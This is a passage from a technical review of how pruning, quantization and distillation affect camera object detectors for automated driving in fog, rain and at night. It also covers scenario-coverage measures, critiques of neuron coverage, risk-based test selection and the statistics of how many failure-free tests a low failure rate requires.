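Pruning tends to reduce accuracy more for rarer classes, though rarity may not be the only cause, since pedestrians and bicycles are also smaller than cars and harder to distinguish from the background. When Cygert and Czyżewski trained the networks with more weight on rare classes, mAP on Cityscapes rose by 0.7 points without pruning and by 1.9 points with 70% of the filters removed. A pruned network evidently has capacity for rare classes, but with ordinary training that capacity goes to the common ones. Giving more weight to rare weather might help in the same way, but these experiments varied only the weight on classes.

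### Quantized detectors on degraded images

Karimov and colleagues quantized all five sizes of YOLO12 after training and tested them on everyday photographs with artificial noise, blur, low contrast and heavy compression of the image file. Noise did the most damage. They report each loss as a share of the network's own score on clean images, which hides how far the 8-bit versions had already fallen. Converted back to mAP in per cent, averaged over stricter overlap requirements, their results for clean images and weak noise are:

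| Size | Clean, 32-bit | Clean, 8-bit | Weak noise, 32-bit | Weak noise, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 33.3 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Small | 47.6 | 41.1 | 38.8 | 31.4 |
| Medium | 52.3 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 40.2 |
| Large | 53.5 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 41.4 |
| Extra-large | 55.1 | 52.0 | 49.0 | 45.5 |

Quantization lowers the smallest network's score by seven points with or without noise. In the larger networks, noise increases this loss, most clearly in the second-largest, where it rises from 2.7 to 5.6 points. The smallest networks lose the most to quantization on clean images, and they are also the most likely to run on cheap computers.

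Reducing image contrast lowered most versions' scores by less than 2%, whatever their precision. This is only weak evidence against the idea that quantization erases faint signals, because the test was mild and left the images with 40 to 70% of their contrast. In fog with 100 m of visibility, a car keeps 40 to 70% of its contrast at distances of 12 to 31 m. At 50 m it keeps 22%, and nobody has shown that an 8-bit detector performs as well as a 32-bit one at that level.

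The damage from quantization is easier to find at 4 bits. In *Recti-Q* (2026), quantizing image classifiers to 4 bits appeared harmless on clean photographs, but on photographs with altered contrast, one classifier lost 5.62 percentage points of accuracy compared with its 32-bit version. This case was unusually severe, and classifying a photograph is easier than finding a distant car in it. The name of the setting, W4, suggests that only the weights had 4 bits. If so, the loss comes from errors in the weights rather than from rounding a faint signal to zero.

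### Calibrating on degraded images

If engineers calibrate a network only on clean images, the chosen quantization steps may not suit degraded ones. Karimov and colleagues therefore tried a calibration set in which half of the 1,000 images were artificially degraded. For most network sizes and types of degradation, the results were almost the same as with clean calibration images. For three of the five network sizes, the two calibration sets gave scores on clean images within 0.01 points of each other.

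A likely reason is that the range still had to fit the clean half of the set. Low-contrast images produce small values, but adding them doesn't remove the large values that make the steps coarse.

Karimov and colleagues consider the largest network a notable exception because it lost a smaller share of its score with mixed calibration. Most of this advantage disappears in absolute terms, because mixed calibration had lowered the score on clean images from 52.0% to 50.3%. Both versions scored 45.5% with weak noise and 44.2% with blur. Mixed calibration was better only with stronger noise, at 36.2% against 34.0%.

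For weak noise, mixed calibration also raised the score of the second-largest network by 2.8 points but lowered that of the medium one by 2.3, which the study doesn't explain. Opposite changes of this size suggest that a single calibration run is not enough to judge the method.

In Karimov and colleagues' tests on this graphics card, the 16-bit version was slightly faster than INT8 at every size and lost almost no accuracy, although they credit INT8 with the greatest gain in speed. INT8 still takes half as much memory, and a vehicle chip built for integer arithmetic may run it faster. On a small embedded computer, Hasan and Peng found that INT8 was slower than FP16 in 17 of 104 cases. A team should therefore measure the speed on its own hardware before it gives up any accuracy.

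### Pruning followed by distillation

Teams often prune a network and then use distillation to recover the lost performance. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compressing Multi-Task Model for Autonomous Driving via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* for a network that finds vehicles, the drivable area and lane lines at once. They estimated the importance of each channel (the output of one filter) by multiplying its value by its gradient, which approximates how much the loss would change without it. They kept channels that were very important to at least one task and preferred to remove those where the tasks' gradients conflicted. They then trained the pruned network to match both the original network's internal features and the labels.

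On BDD100K, the number of weights fell by about a third, from 34.3 to 23.1 million:

| | Original | Pruned and distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for objects | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| mAP | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| mIoU for the drivable area | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| IoU for lane lines | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| Images per second | 32.6 | 32.7 |

The share of objects the network misses rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, about a quarter more misses, though Wang and colleagues call the decrease in detection minor. The network needs less memory but runs no faster on the graphics card they used.

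In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training images, pruning by importance alone cut recall from 92.1% to 82.5%. Taking conflicts between tasks into account raised it to 86.5%, and distillation raised it to 91.8%.

The study gives no figures by weather or time of day, although BDD100K labels its images with both. It includes only a few example pictures, and in the night scene the compressed network missed a lane line that the original found. One picture cannot show how often this happens, but splitting the existing results by condition would have required no new images or training.

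*Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation mainly preserves accuracy on familiar images, and that the student often loses some of the foundation model's robustness on unfamiliar ones. The paper proposes teaching the student general features first, then freezing them while it learns the task. Compared with existing methods, this raised scores on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 10.6% for ordinary students and 1.9% for students that were themselves foundation models.

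Kothandaraman and colleagues compared different image sets for distillation. They had labels for American street scenes but not for the German scenes used in the test. On the German scenes, the teacher scored 42.3% mIoU and the student 38.3% before distillation. Distillation on American images raised the student to 42.3%, and distillation on unlabelled German images raised it to 43.7%. The German images helped more, as the hypothesis predicts, but American images alone produced about three quarters of the same gain. Distillation can thus transfer more of the teacher's behaviour than the training images cover, at least between two sets of mostly ordinary street scenes.

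### Making every version drive

In September 2026, Irfan and colleagues tested compression on a simulated robot car that drove itself through five courses. Some courses had pedestrians crossing the road, some had a stop sign, and the hardest had both. One camera network detected signs and people, and another estimated the car's position in the lane. A very small control network turned their outputs into speed and steering.

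Only the control network went through compression. Pruning cut it from 73,986 weights to 6,210. Every version drove each course eight times, and it passed a course only if it met every requirement, such as avoiding collisions and stopping at the line, and did not fall too far behind the original:

| Version of the control network | Courses passed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 5 | none |
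| Quantized to INT8 without pruning | 5 of 5 | none |
| Pruned | 0 of 5 | leaves the lane or runs the stop line |
| Pruned, distilled on the hardest course only | 2 of 5 | fails the courses without a stop sign |
| Pruned, distilled on all five courses | 5 of 5 | none |
| The same, then converted to FP16 | 5 of 5 | none |
| The same, then quantized to INT8 | 3 of 5 | stops at the line and never sets off again |
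| The same, with quantization-aware training for INT8 | 3 of 5 | runs the stop line |

A comparison of two distilled students gives the clearest support for the hypothesis that a student network learns its teacher's behaviour only in the situations it was trained on. Both students had the same teacher, loss and training time. The one trained only on the hardest course couldn't follow an ordinary lane on the easier courses.

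INT8 quantization was harmless for the original network but not for the pruned and repaired one. A network can therefore pass a test after either pruning or quantization alone and still fail after both. Comparing steering commands would not have caught the problem. The version that ran the stop line would have scored better on similarity to the original than the version that waited there indefinitely.

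Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that results for such a tiny network may not carry over to larger ones. The simulator had no fog, rain or snow, and eight drives per course are too few to reveal rare failures. The experiment also didn't compress the camera networks, so it provides no evidence about missed objects. It does give a reason to test perception networks after each compression step, because a test of only the final version could not have shown that pruning broke the driving, distillation repaired it and quantization broke part of it again.

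### Real fog, rain and snow

No known published study compares the same detector before and after pruning or quantization in real fog, rain or snow. The best available evidence for pruning is the comparison by day and at night, and there seems to be no such comparison for quantization.

The small distilled detector that Zhang and colleagues trained with labels from a foundation model scored 4.5 points below its teacher in real fog, 3.5 at night, 5.3 in rain and 4.8 in snow. There is no matching comparison in clear weather, so it is unclear whether the gap is wider in these conditions.

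Networks that were small from the start offer some indirect evidence. Mahin and colleagues tested a small and a medium version of YOLOv8 in all four conditions of ACDC. The table shows the share of pedestrians each of them found:

| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 44.6% | 39.5% | 33.6% | 39.5% | 25.1% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 54.4% | 45.8% | 41.4% | 48.1% | 31.7% |
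| Small as a share of medium | 82% | 86% | 81% | 82% | 79% |

The small network finds about four fifths as many pedestrians as the medium one, whatever the weather. Low capacity therefore doesn't seem to reduce detection proportionally more in bad weather than in clear weather. But both networks were trained only on clear daytime images, so this comparison doesn't test whether low capacity limits what a network can learn and retain from images of fog.

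A small network can also perform well in bad weather if it is trained for it. *LiDSeg* (2026) describes a compact segmentation network that learned first from pairs of clear and artificially degraded images, then from labelled ACDC images. It reached 75.07% mIoU on ACDC, level with the much larger HRNet, though night remained its weakest condition. The result is partly due to the extra training, which HRNet did not have. For a team that must run a detector on a cheap computer, training a compact network on bad weather may be safer than heavily pruning a large one.

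### What to test again after compression

A comparison of the original and compressed networks should use the same images and check each object separately. If the original finds 80 of 100 cars in fog and the compressed network finds 79, the compressed network may have missed 12 cars that the original found and detected 11 that the original missed. If the 12 are all more than 40 m away and the 11 are all closer, the detection range has shrunk although recall has barely changed. The team therefore needs separate results for each condition, distance and class, and enough foggy images to fill those groups.

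The confidence threshold also needs to be rechecked after compression. If compression lowers the scores of distant cars from 0.55 to 0.48, a threshold of 0.5 now discards them. Lowering the threshold may recover them, but the team then has to recount false detections, which can cause needless braking.

The speed calculation uses both the new detection range and the new computing time. With braking at 5 m/s², a range of 54 m allowed about 20.8 m/s. If quantization saves 43 ms per image, as it did for the largest YOLO12, but reduces the range to 48 m, the permitted speed falls to 19.7 m/s, because the time saved adds only about 0.2 m/s. Recorded drives in fog, unlike single images, can show whether the compressed network misses objects for longer at a time.

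Some safety measures depend on the detector's internal values, which pruning and quantization change. A learned degradation monitor that uses the detector's features then receives different inputs, so the team has to set the monitor's alarm threshold again and recount the cases where detector and monitor fail together. A mathematical proof about the original weights does not apply to the new ones.

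Irfan and colleagues recommend testing after every stage of compression. They also recommend treating the choice of images or situations for distillation as relevant to safety, with as much attention to coverage as for the test set. Calibration images deserve similar care, even though adding degraded images brought little benefit in the YOLO12 tests.

The last round of tests has to run on the computer that goes into the car, because the software that prepares a network for a chip sets which operations run in 8 bits and which keep more precision, and these settings can differ between chips. Hasan and Peng, for example, measured accuracy on a server processor and speed on an embedded one, using a separate version of each network for each processor. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a car maker needs both measurements from the version it ships. The tests should include complete drives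 in which the car stops behind an obstacle in fog and sets off again once the road is clear.

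## What scenario coverage measures

A team can test its detector thousands of times and still leave out fog at night. To find such gaps, engineers measure scenario coverage, the share of a defined set of scenarios, or of combinations of conditions, that they have tested. The percentage depends heavily on how the team defines the set. Suppose it describes its tests by six factors:

| Factor | Values | Number |
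|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, fog, rain, snow | 4 |
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Object | car, lorry, pedestrian, cyclist | 4 |
| Colour of the object | light, grey, dark | 3 |
| Distance | 25, 50, 100, 150 m | 4 |
| Road | motorway, country road, main street, side street, car park | 5 |

The team runs 40 tests, each with a different combination of values. Depending on what it counts, its coverage could be anything from 1.4% to 100% (the last two results are invented for illustration):

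| Kind of coverage | What the team counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ODD conditions | single values, such as "fog" or "night" | 23 of 23, or 100% |
| Combinations | sets of six values, one for each factor | 40 of 2,880, or 1.4% |
| Scenario types weighted by exposure | driving time spent in the types of situation tested | 97% |
| Activations | units in the network that respond strongly to at least one test image | 850 of 1,000, or 85% |

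Coverage of ODD conditions is the easiest to achieve. Five well-chosen tests can include all 23 values, but the only test in fog might take place by day, so fog at night would go untested.

Weighting scenario types by exposure, meaning their share of driving time, requires records of real traffic. If following a vehicle, driving on an open road and crossing junctions make up 97% of driving time, testing these three types gives 97% coverage. A stationary car in the lane may account for 0.01% of driving time, so leaving it out of the tests hardly changes coverage, even though hitting one can kill people.

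### Pairs and triples

Few teams could stage all 2,880 combinations on a test track. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values occur together at least once, such as fog with night and fog with a pedestrian. The six factors give 219 such pairs, and each test contains 15 of them. At least 20 tests are needed, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of road and weather and each test contains only one. Covering all 1,105 triples takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 tests. The actual numbers may be somewhat higher, because the same tests must also cover all the other pairs or triples.

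Testing pairs or triples of values finds a large share of the faults in ordinary software, because most known faults depend on only a few values. For example, if a programmer types a plus instead of a minus in the code for fog at night, the program runs that line whenever both conditions hold. Any test in fog at night can then reveal the mistake, whatever the road or the object.

A detector can have similar weaknesses. In an earlier example, a detector missed a pedestrian only when fog and a grey coat together lowered its confidence. That failure depends on weather, object and colour, which have 48 combinations. A set of twenty tests that covers every pair can't include all 48, so it may leave out the grey pedestrian in fog. A set that covers every triple must include this pedestrian, but perhaps only at 25 m, so the team could still miss a failure that occurs only at 100 m or more.

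### Failures inside a tested cell

Each combination of values is a cell, and the team marks it as covered once a test has passed. In an ordinary program, one test can often represent a whole cell because every input in it runs through the same lines of code. A neural network also performs the same kind of arithmetic on every image, but the result depends on millions of pixel values that the cell does not specify.

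For example, the cell "fog, day, pedestrian, grey, 50 m, side street" includes people walking or crouching, in front of hedges or pale walls, in fog of any density. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of these images, a single test still has a 90% chance of passing.

Smaller cells help only partly. Doubling the number of values for every factor raises the number of cells from 2,880 to 184,320, and each cell still contains countless images. The white car that a network misses at noon would probably still be in a cell that the team has marked as covered.

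*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method called GUARD, which uses a statistical model to divide the parameter ranges into regions without first cutting them into fixed cells. This suits speed and distance, where neighbouring values usually give similar results, but the appearance of a coat or a background can't be ordered on a scale like that.

Combinatorial testing is still worth doing for a network because it can find weaknesses that affect most images in a cell. But one passed test in a cell shows only that the detector doesn't fail there every time. The number of tests a cell needs depends on the failure rate the team wants to rule out.

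### Counting the network's activations

Categories such as "fog" may not match the conditions in which a network fails, so some researchers measure activity inside the network instead. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as an alternative to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test set runs. Code coverage is of little use for a network because a single image runs nearly all of the code that computes its output.

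Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output, scaled to between 0 and 1 within each layer, exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four have outputs above 0 but only one is above 0.75, so coverage is 67% with t = 0 and 17% with t = 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits gave 57.7% coverage for one network and 83.6% for another.

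Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes a test set better. They took two standard algorithms for generating adversarial examples and added a term that favors images that activate more neurons. Using eight networks, two of which predict steering angles, they generated 2,095 test sets and compared each set's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. As they increased the weight of the added term, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%.

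Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the network's predictions less varied. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as an 8, although all ten digits had been equally common in the original set. They also found that many driving scenes generated by *DeepXplore* and a similar tool, DeepTest, had turned completely white but still had their original steering labels.

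If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both objects activates both neurons and gives full neuron coverage, but a test set with only that image has no vehicle without a stop sign and no empty road. Similarly, a foggy image that activates the same neurons as a clear one adds nothing to neuron coverage, even if the network misses the car in the foggy image.

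These experiments used deliberately altered images, not bad weather, and Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. But two other papers also give reasons to doubt its value. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier high-coverage tests probably found faults because their algorithms searched for adversarial examples, not because of the coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020), which concerns perception in automated driving, describes the link between high neuron coverage and safety-related qualities as elusive.

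Researchers have since proposed many other activation measures, more than a dozen of which appear in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). One from 2023, NLC, has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how strongly they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that adding tests can lower this score. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

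To avoid such decreases, the NLC program ignores any test that would lower the score, so the score depends on the order of the tests. If the images with +5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. If they come last, the program ignores them and the score is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a large set of photographs 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing.

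Kim and colleagues also criticise how researchers evaluate these measures. They argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set of extreme cases can find many faults but cover little. They still recommend comparing measures by how they respond to varied faults, including mistakes that developers really make. This comparison is essential for a safety analysis, and none of these studies shows that higher activation coverage helps a team find objects that a detector misses in fog.

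### Crossing conditions with behaviours

An ODD specifies where a vehicle may drive, but not what it must be able to do there. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) therefore proposes counting combinations of conditions and behaviours. It lists 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for towns and five for hubs, where vehicles queue and dock. It combines these with six layers of ODD conditions: road layout, signs and traffic rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information.

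In a worked example from Shinde and colleagues, a vehicle changes lanes on a three-lane highway in rain at night. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane, leaving a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. To pass the test, the first vehicle must keep a minimum time to collision, limit its sideways acceleration and be near the centre of the new lane within 3 seconds of completing the change. Rain and darkness raise the required time to collision by 20% in this example, but the figure is only illustrative.

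Including driving behaviour in scenarios helps in testing camera perception mainly because the behaviour determines which missed detections matter. A tester who counts only weather and light would group a slow depot queue with emergency braking on a motorway, although the two require very different detection ranges.

Shinde and colleagues at Torc Robotics propose the taxonomy but report no experiment on whether it helps find failures. They say it serves as the specification for a trajectory-planning system, which shows only that engineers can use it. They leave a coverage score for future work.

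Such a score would need a manageable set of cells. Combining 21 behaviours with the 2,880 combinations above would give 60,480 cells, including impossible ones such as merging onto a highway in a car park. Coverage cannot reach 100% unless the team removes these. Shinde and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis by Amersbach and Winner, who found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number computers can handle.

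### Labelling real traffic cheaply

Finding out which types of scenario a fleet has encountered requires labelling its recordings. According to Yildiz and colleagues, a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, so 90,000 scenes would take at least 15,000 hours. They developed SCOUT, a small network that labels scenes automatically.

SCOUT labels conflicts, situations with a raised risk of a crash, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The categories come from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. Yildiz and colleagues used 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from a fleet of automated vehicles. A mostly automatic tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them. The researchers trained a vision-language model on 8,000 of these, had it label the 80,000 unlabelled scenes, and used its labels to train SCOUT, which works with features that the vehicle's perception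 software has already computed.

The table compares SCOUT with the vision-language model and with logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Labeller | F1 score | Time per scene | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.84 | 69.4 s | 42.7 GB |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 s | 1.6 GB |
| Logistic regression | 0.58 | 2.4 s | 0.4 GB |

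SCOUT is nearly as accurate as the vision-language model and about ten times as fast, but some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. The vision-language model got every label right in 76.2% of the test scenes but matched only 84.5% of the individual labels. With 68 labels per scene, it would have to get an average of about 44 wrong in the remaining scenes. Yildiz and colleagues may have counted labels differently for the two rates. The number of labels is also unclear, because they report 68 conflict types for the four groups they used, but the counts in their overview of these groups add up to 75.

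Labelling errors matter most for rare conflicts. Suppose a conflict occurs in 10 of the 90,000 scenes. A labeller finds 8 of them but also wrongly reports the conflict in 0.1% of the other scenes, or about 90. The team would count about 98 scenes and consider the conflict well covered, although only 8 of them contain it.

SCOUT's labels do not describe the weather, so a near rear-end collision gets the same label in fog as in sunshine. Yildiz and colleagues report how accurately SCOUT labels scenes but not which conflicts the fleet has yet to encounter. Encountering a conflict also does not show that a vehicle can handle it on its own, particularly as these vehicles always had a safety driver who could intervene.

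### Choosing tests by risk

Even with perfect labels, a team may have time to inspect only a few hundred scenes. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes choosing them by risk. The method, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, divides a dataset into overlapping "slices", each with a named difficulty such as night or glare. For pedestrian detection, a language model suggested slices and Hüger kept six that simple software could recognise. He gave each a weight by judging four things:

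weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability.

Overreliance is the risk that people trust the detector too much because its average results are good. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices. For example, an image with a small pedestrian (0.15), a pedestrian close to a vehicle (0.23) and a crowd (0.08) scores 0.46.

Hüger applied this to 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset and compared the 200 images with the highest scores with 200 chosen at random. The table shows how common each slice was:

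| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 images | Random 200 | Highest-scoring 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

In the main result, 98.5% of the highest-scoring images revealed a critical failure, compared with 34.0% of the random ones. Most of this gap probably comes from the definition of a critical failure, which requires the detector, YOLOv8n, to miss at least one pedestrian in an image that belongs to a slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 had a score of zero and belong to no slice, so they can't count as critical failures even if the detector misses pedestrians in them. Random selection could therefore average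 at most 36.6%. Choosing 200 images at random from the 366 in a slice would probably have given about 93%, so the weights added little.

The detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random images but only 87.3% in the supposedly more difficult ones. One reason is that the software uses the detector's own boxes to recognise small pedestrians, crowds and pedestrians close to vehicles. An image in which the detector misses everyone can't enter any of these three slices and may get a score of zero. Hüger acknowledges that the detector's failures may also affect the slices. Using human labels or a different detector to assign images to slices would reduce this problem.

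The most useful part of RISC is its rule that a team publishes its results but states which slices have too little evidence, although Hüger doesn't specify how many images are enough. In his experiment, only two of the 1,000 images showed night and three showed glare, and there were no slices for fog, rain or snow. The selection left out all three glare images because enough other images scored higher. Hüger suggests adding quotas for each slice, which would have kept the glare images but could not have provided more of them.

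### Filling rare cells by simulation

Some cells cover conditions so rare that a team could wait years to record a single example. Suppose a fleet spends one hour in 2,000 in dense fog at night, and encounters a stationary car in its lane once every 500 of those hours. It would drive a million hours, on average, for each encounter. A simulator can produce thousands in a day, with different speeds, distances and colours of car.

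The team can render the whole scene or alter images of real roads. DeepRoad, an earlier tool that Harel-Canada and colleagues describe, uses a generative network to make recorded scenes look rainy or snowy. Its developers found new driving errors with these images, but flaws in the generated images could also cause such errors.

Simulation can provide good evidence about the software that uses the detector's output. If the detector first detects an object at 50 m, a simulator can calculate fairly accurately whether the car stops in time, because the physics of braking is well understood. The quality of simulation evidence about the detector itself depends on whether simulated images affect it as real ones would. Dense fog at night is particularly difficult to simulate, because the standard fog formula assumes even light. Agnihotri and colleagues' results for artificial fog and night are another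 reason for caution.

A team can check its simulator in a neighbouring cell for which it has real images. Suppose the detector finds 80% of cars at 50 m in real light fog at night. If it finds 82% in the simulated version, the team can place some trust in a simulated result for dense fog. If it finds 95%, the simulated images are too easy and the result for dense fog is probably too optimistic. Close agreement in light fog doesn't guarantee an accurate result in dense fog, because noise and scattered headlight beams matter more as the fog thickens.

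A simulated failure gives the team a specific case to reproduce on a test track or in a fog chamber. A simulated pass is weaker evidence, because the detector may have recognised the car by sharp edges that a real camera would not have recorded. The team should therefore count simulated tests and tests on real images separately. If it has tested all 2,880 cells, but 2,500 of them only in simulation, its coverage is 13% with real images alone and 100% with simulated images included.

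## How much testing a low failure rate requires

After one passed test in a cell, the detector's failure rate there could still be almost anything. Suppose it misses the object in a share p of encounters. Its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

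p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation holds for large n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Doing this separately for each of the 2,880 combinations in the coverage example would take about 86 million tests.

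A detector with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass the series one time in twenty. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the general formula for the number of tests, −ln(α)/p, where p is the failure-rate limit and α is the accepted chance that such a detector passes. Lowering α from 5% to 0.01% raises the number from 30,000 to about 92,000. With α at 5%, a team that plans to tolerate one miss needs about 47,000 tests. It can't retrain the network after a miss and continue the count, because the earlier tests were of a different network.

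### Why video frames are not separate tests

Tests are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Successive video frames are far from independent, because they show the same car through the same fog.

If n results from one group have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this standard formula for people's ratings, but it also applies to frames. If ρ were 0.9, for example, the factor for the 120 frames in which the detector misses the grey car would be about 108, so together they would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent tests.

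The correlation between successive errors depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception, treats position errors as independent if precipitation causes them, but not if an oncoming car's reflective surface does, because that surface stays the same. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation is left after 10 m of driving. That seems optimistic for the grey car, which the same fog can hide for 100 m.

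Counting a whole encounter as one test is safer. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also supports this choice with simulations. When a car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

Even encounters can be correlated, for example when they occur on the same night. Suppose a team records 1,000 encounters on 20 foggy nights, 50 per night, and results from the same night have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then smaller by a factor of 5.9, so the 1,000 encounters provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. The encounters also have to resemble a random sample of the driving in question. Repeating one test-track scenario 30,000 times, with the same dummy car and the same kind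 of fog, would give a precise failure rate for that scenario but not for driving in fog generally.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known use of the zero-failure limit concerns whole vehicles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

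That is the most favourable case. The report's other calculations allow for deaths during the test:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
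| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. The years needed depend on the fleet. With 10,000 vehicles, the 275 million miles could be covered in six weeks (Kalra, 2016, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*). The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would lower the requirement to about 64 million miles.

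The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that the software doesn't change. It also treats the human death rate as known and fixed, although the rate changes over time and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in the US in 1994. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before vehicles go on sale. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for deaths, but much less strongly for crashes.

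A perception team can count misses, which are far more common than deaths, but it then has to know how often a miss leads to harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) links misses to harm by multiplying the rate of misses by the probability of a dangerous traffic situation in each speed range. The model assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed, but the paper notes that this may not hold because a faster vehicle must also detect more distant objects.

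Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing required if the networks' errors are independent. If two networks each miss 1 object in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in 10,000. A team could then test each network about 370 times instead of testing the pair 30,000 times. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights, the networks' errors still had a correlation close to 0.60. With that correlation, the two networks would fail together in 0.6% of cases, 60 times as often as with independent errors. These were small classifiers for simple images, so the figure may not apply to driving, but a team that wants to assume independence has to measure the correlation between its own networks' errors.

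### Adding up the risk by condition

If every failure does equal harm, the total risk is the sum, over all conditions, of exposure times failure rate. Suppose fog makes up 1% of encounters, and the detector fails in 2% of encounters in fog and 0.01% of the others:

0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003.

The total is 3 failures in 10,000 encounters, and fog accounts for two of them.

In practice the team knows neither the failure rates nor the exposure exactly. Say it has tested 30,000 encounters outside fog without a failure, which gives a limit of 0.01%, and believes that fog makes up between 0.5% and 2% of encounters. The table shows the limit on total failures per 10,000 encounters, depending on how many clean tests the team has in fog:

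| Fog's share of encounters | 300 clean tests in fog | 3,000 clean tests in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Uncertainty about exposure doubles the result with 300 tests in fog but hardly matters with 3,000, so more testing in fog can make up for poor weather statistics. If the two limits each hold with 95% confidence, the combined limit is guaranteed to hold with only 90%. To keep 95% for the combined limit, the team has to use 97.5% for each, which replaces 3/n with about 3.7/n.

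Pooling the encounters gives a lower overall limit, but that limit is correct only while fog keeps its 1% share. A random sample of 30,300 encounters without a failure, 300 of them in fog, has an overall limit of 1 in 10,000, half the 2.0 in the table. The detector might still fail in 1% of encounters in fog, so if the manufacturer sells the car in a region where fog makes up 10% of encounters, the overall limit rises to about 11 in 10,000. The separate limits remain valid there, and the team only has to change their weights.

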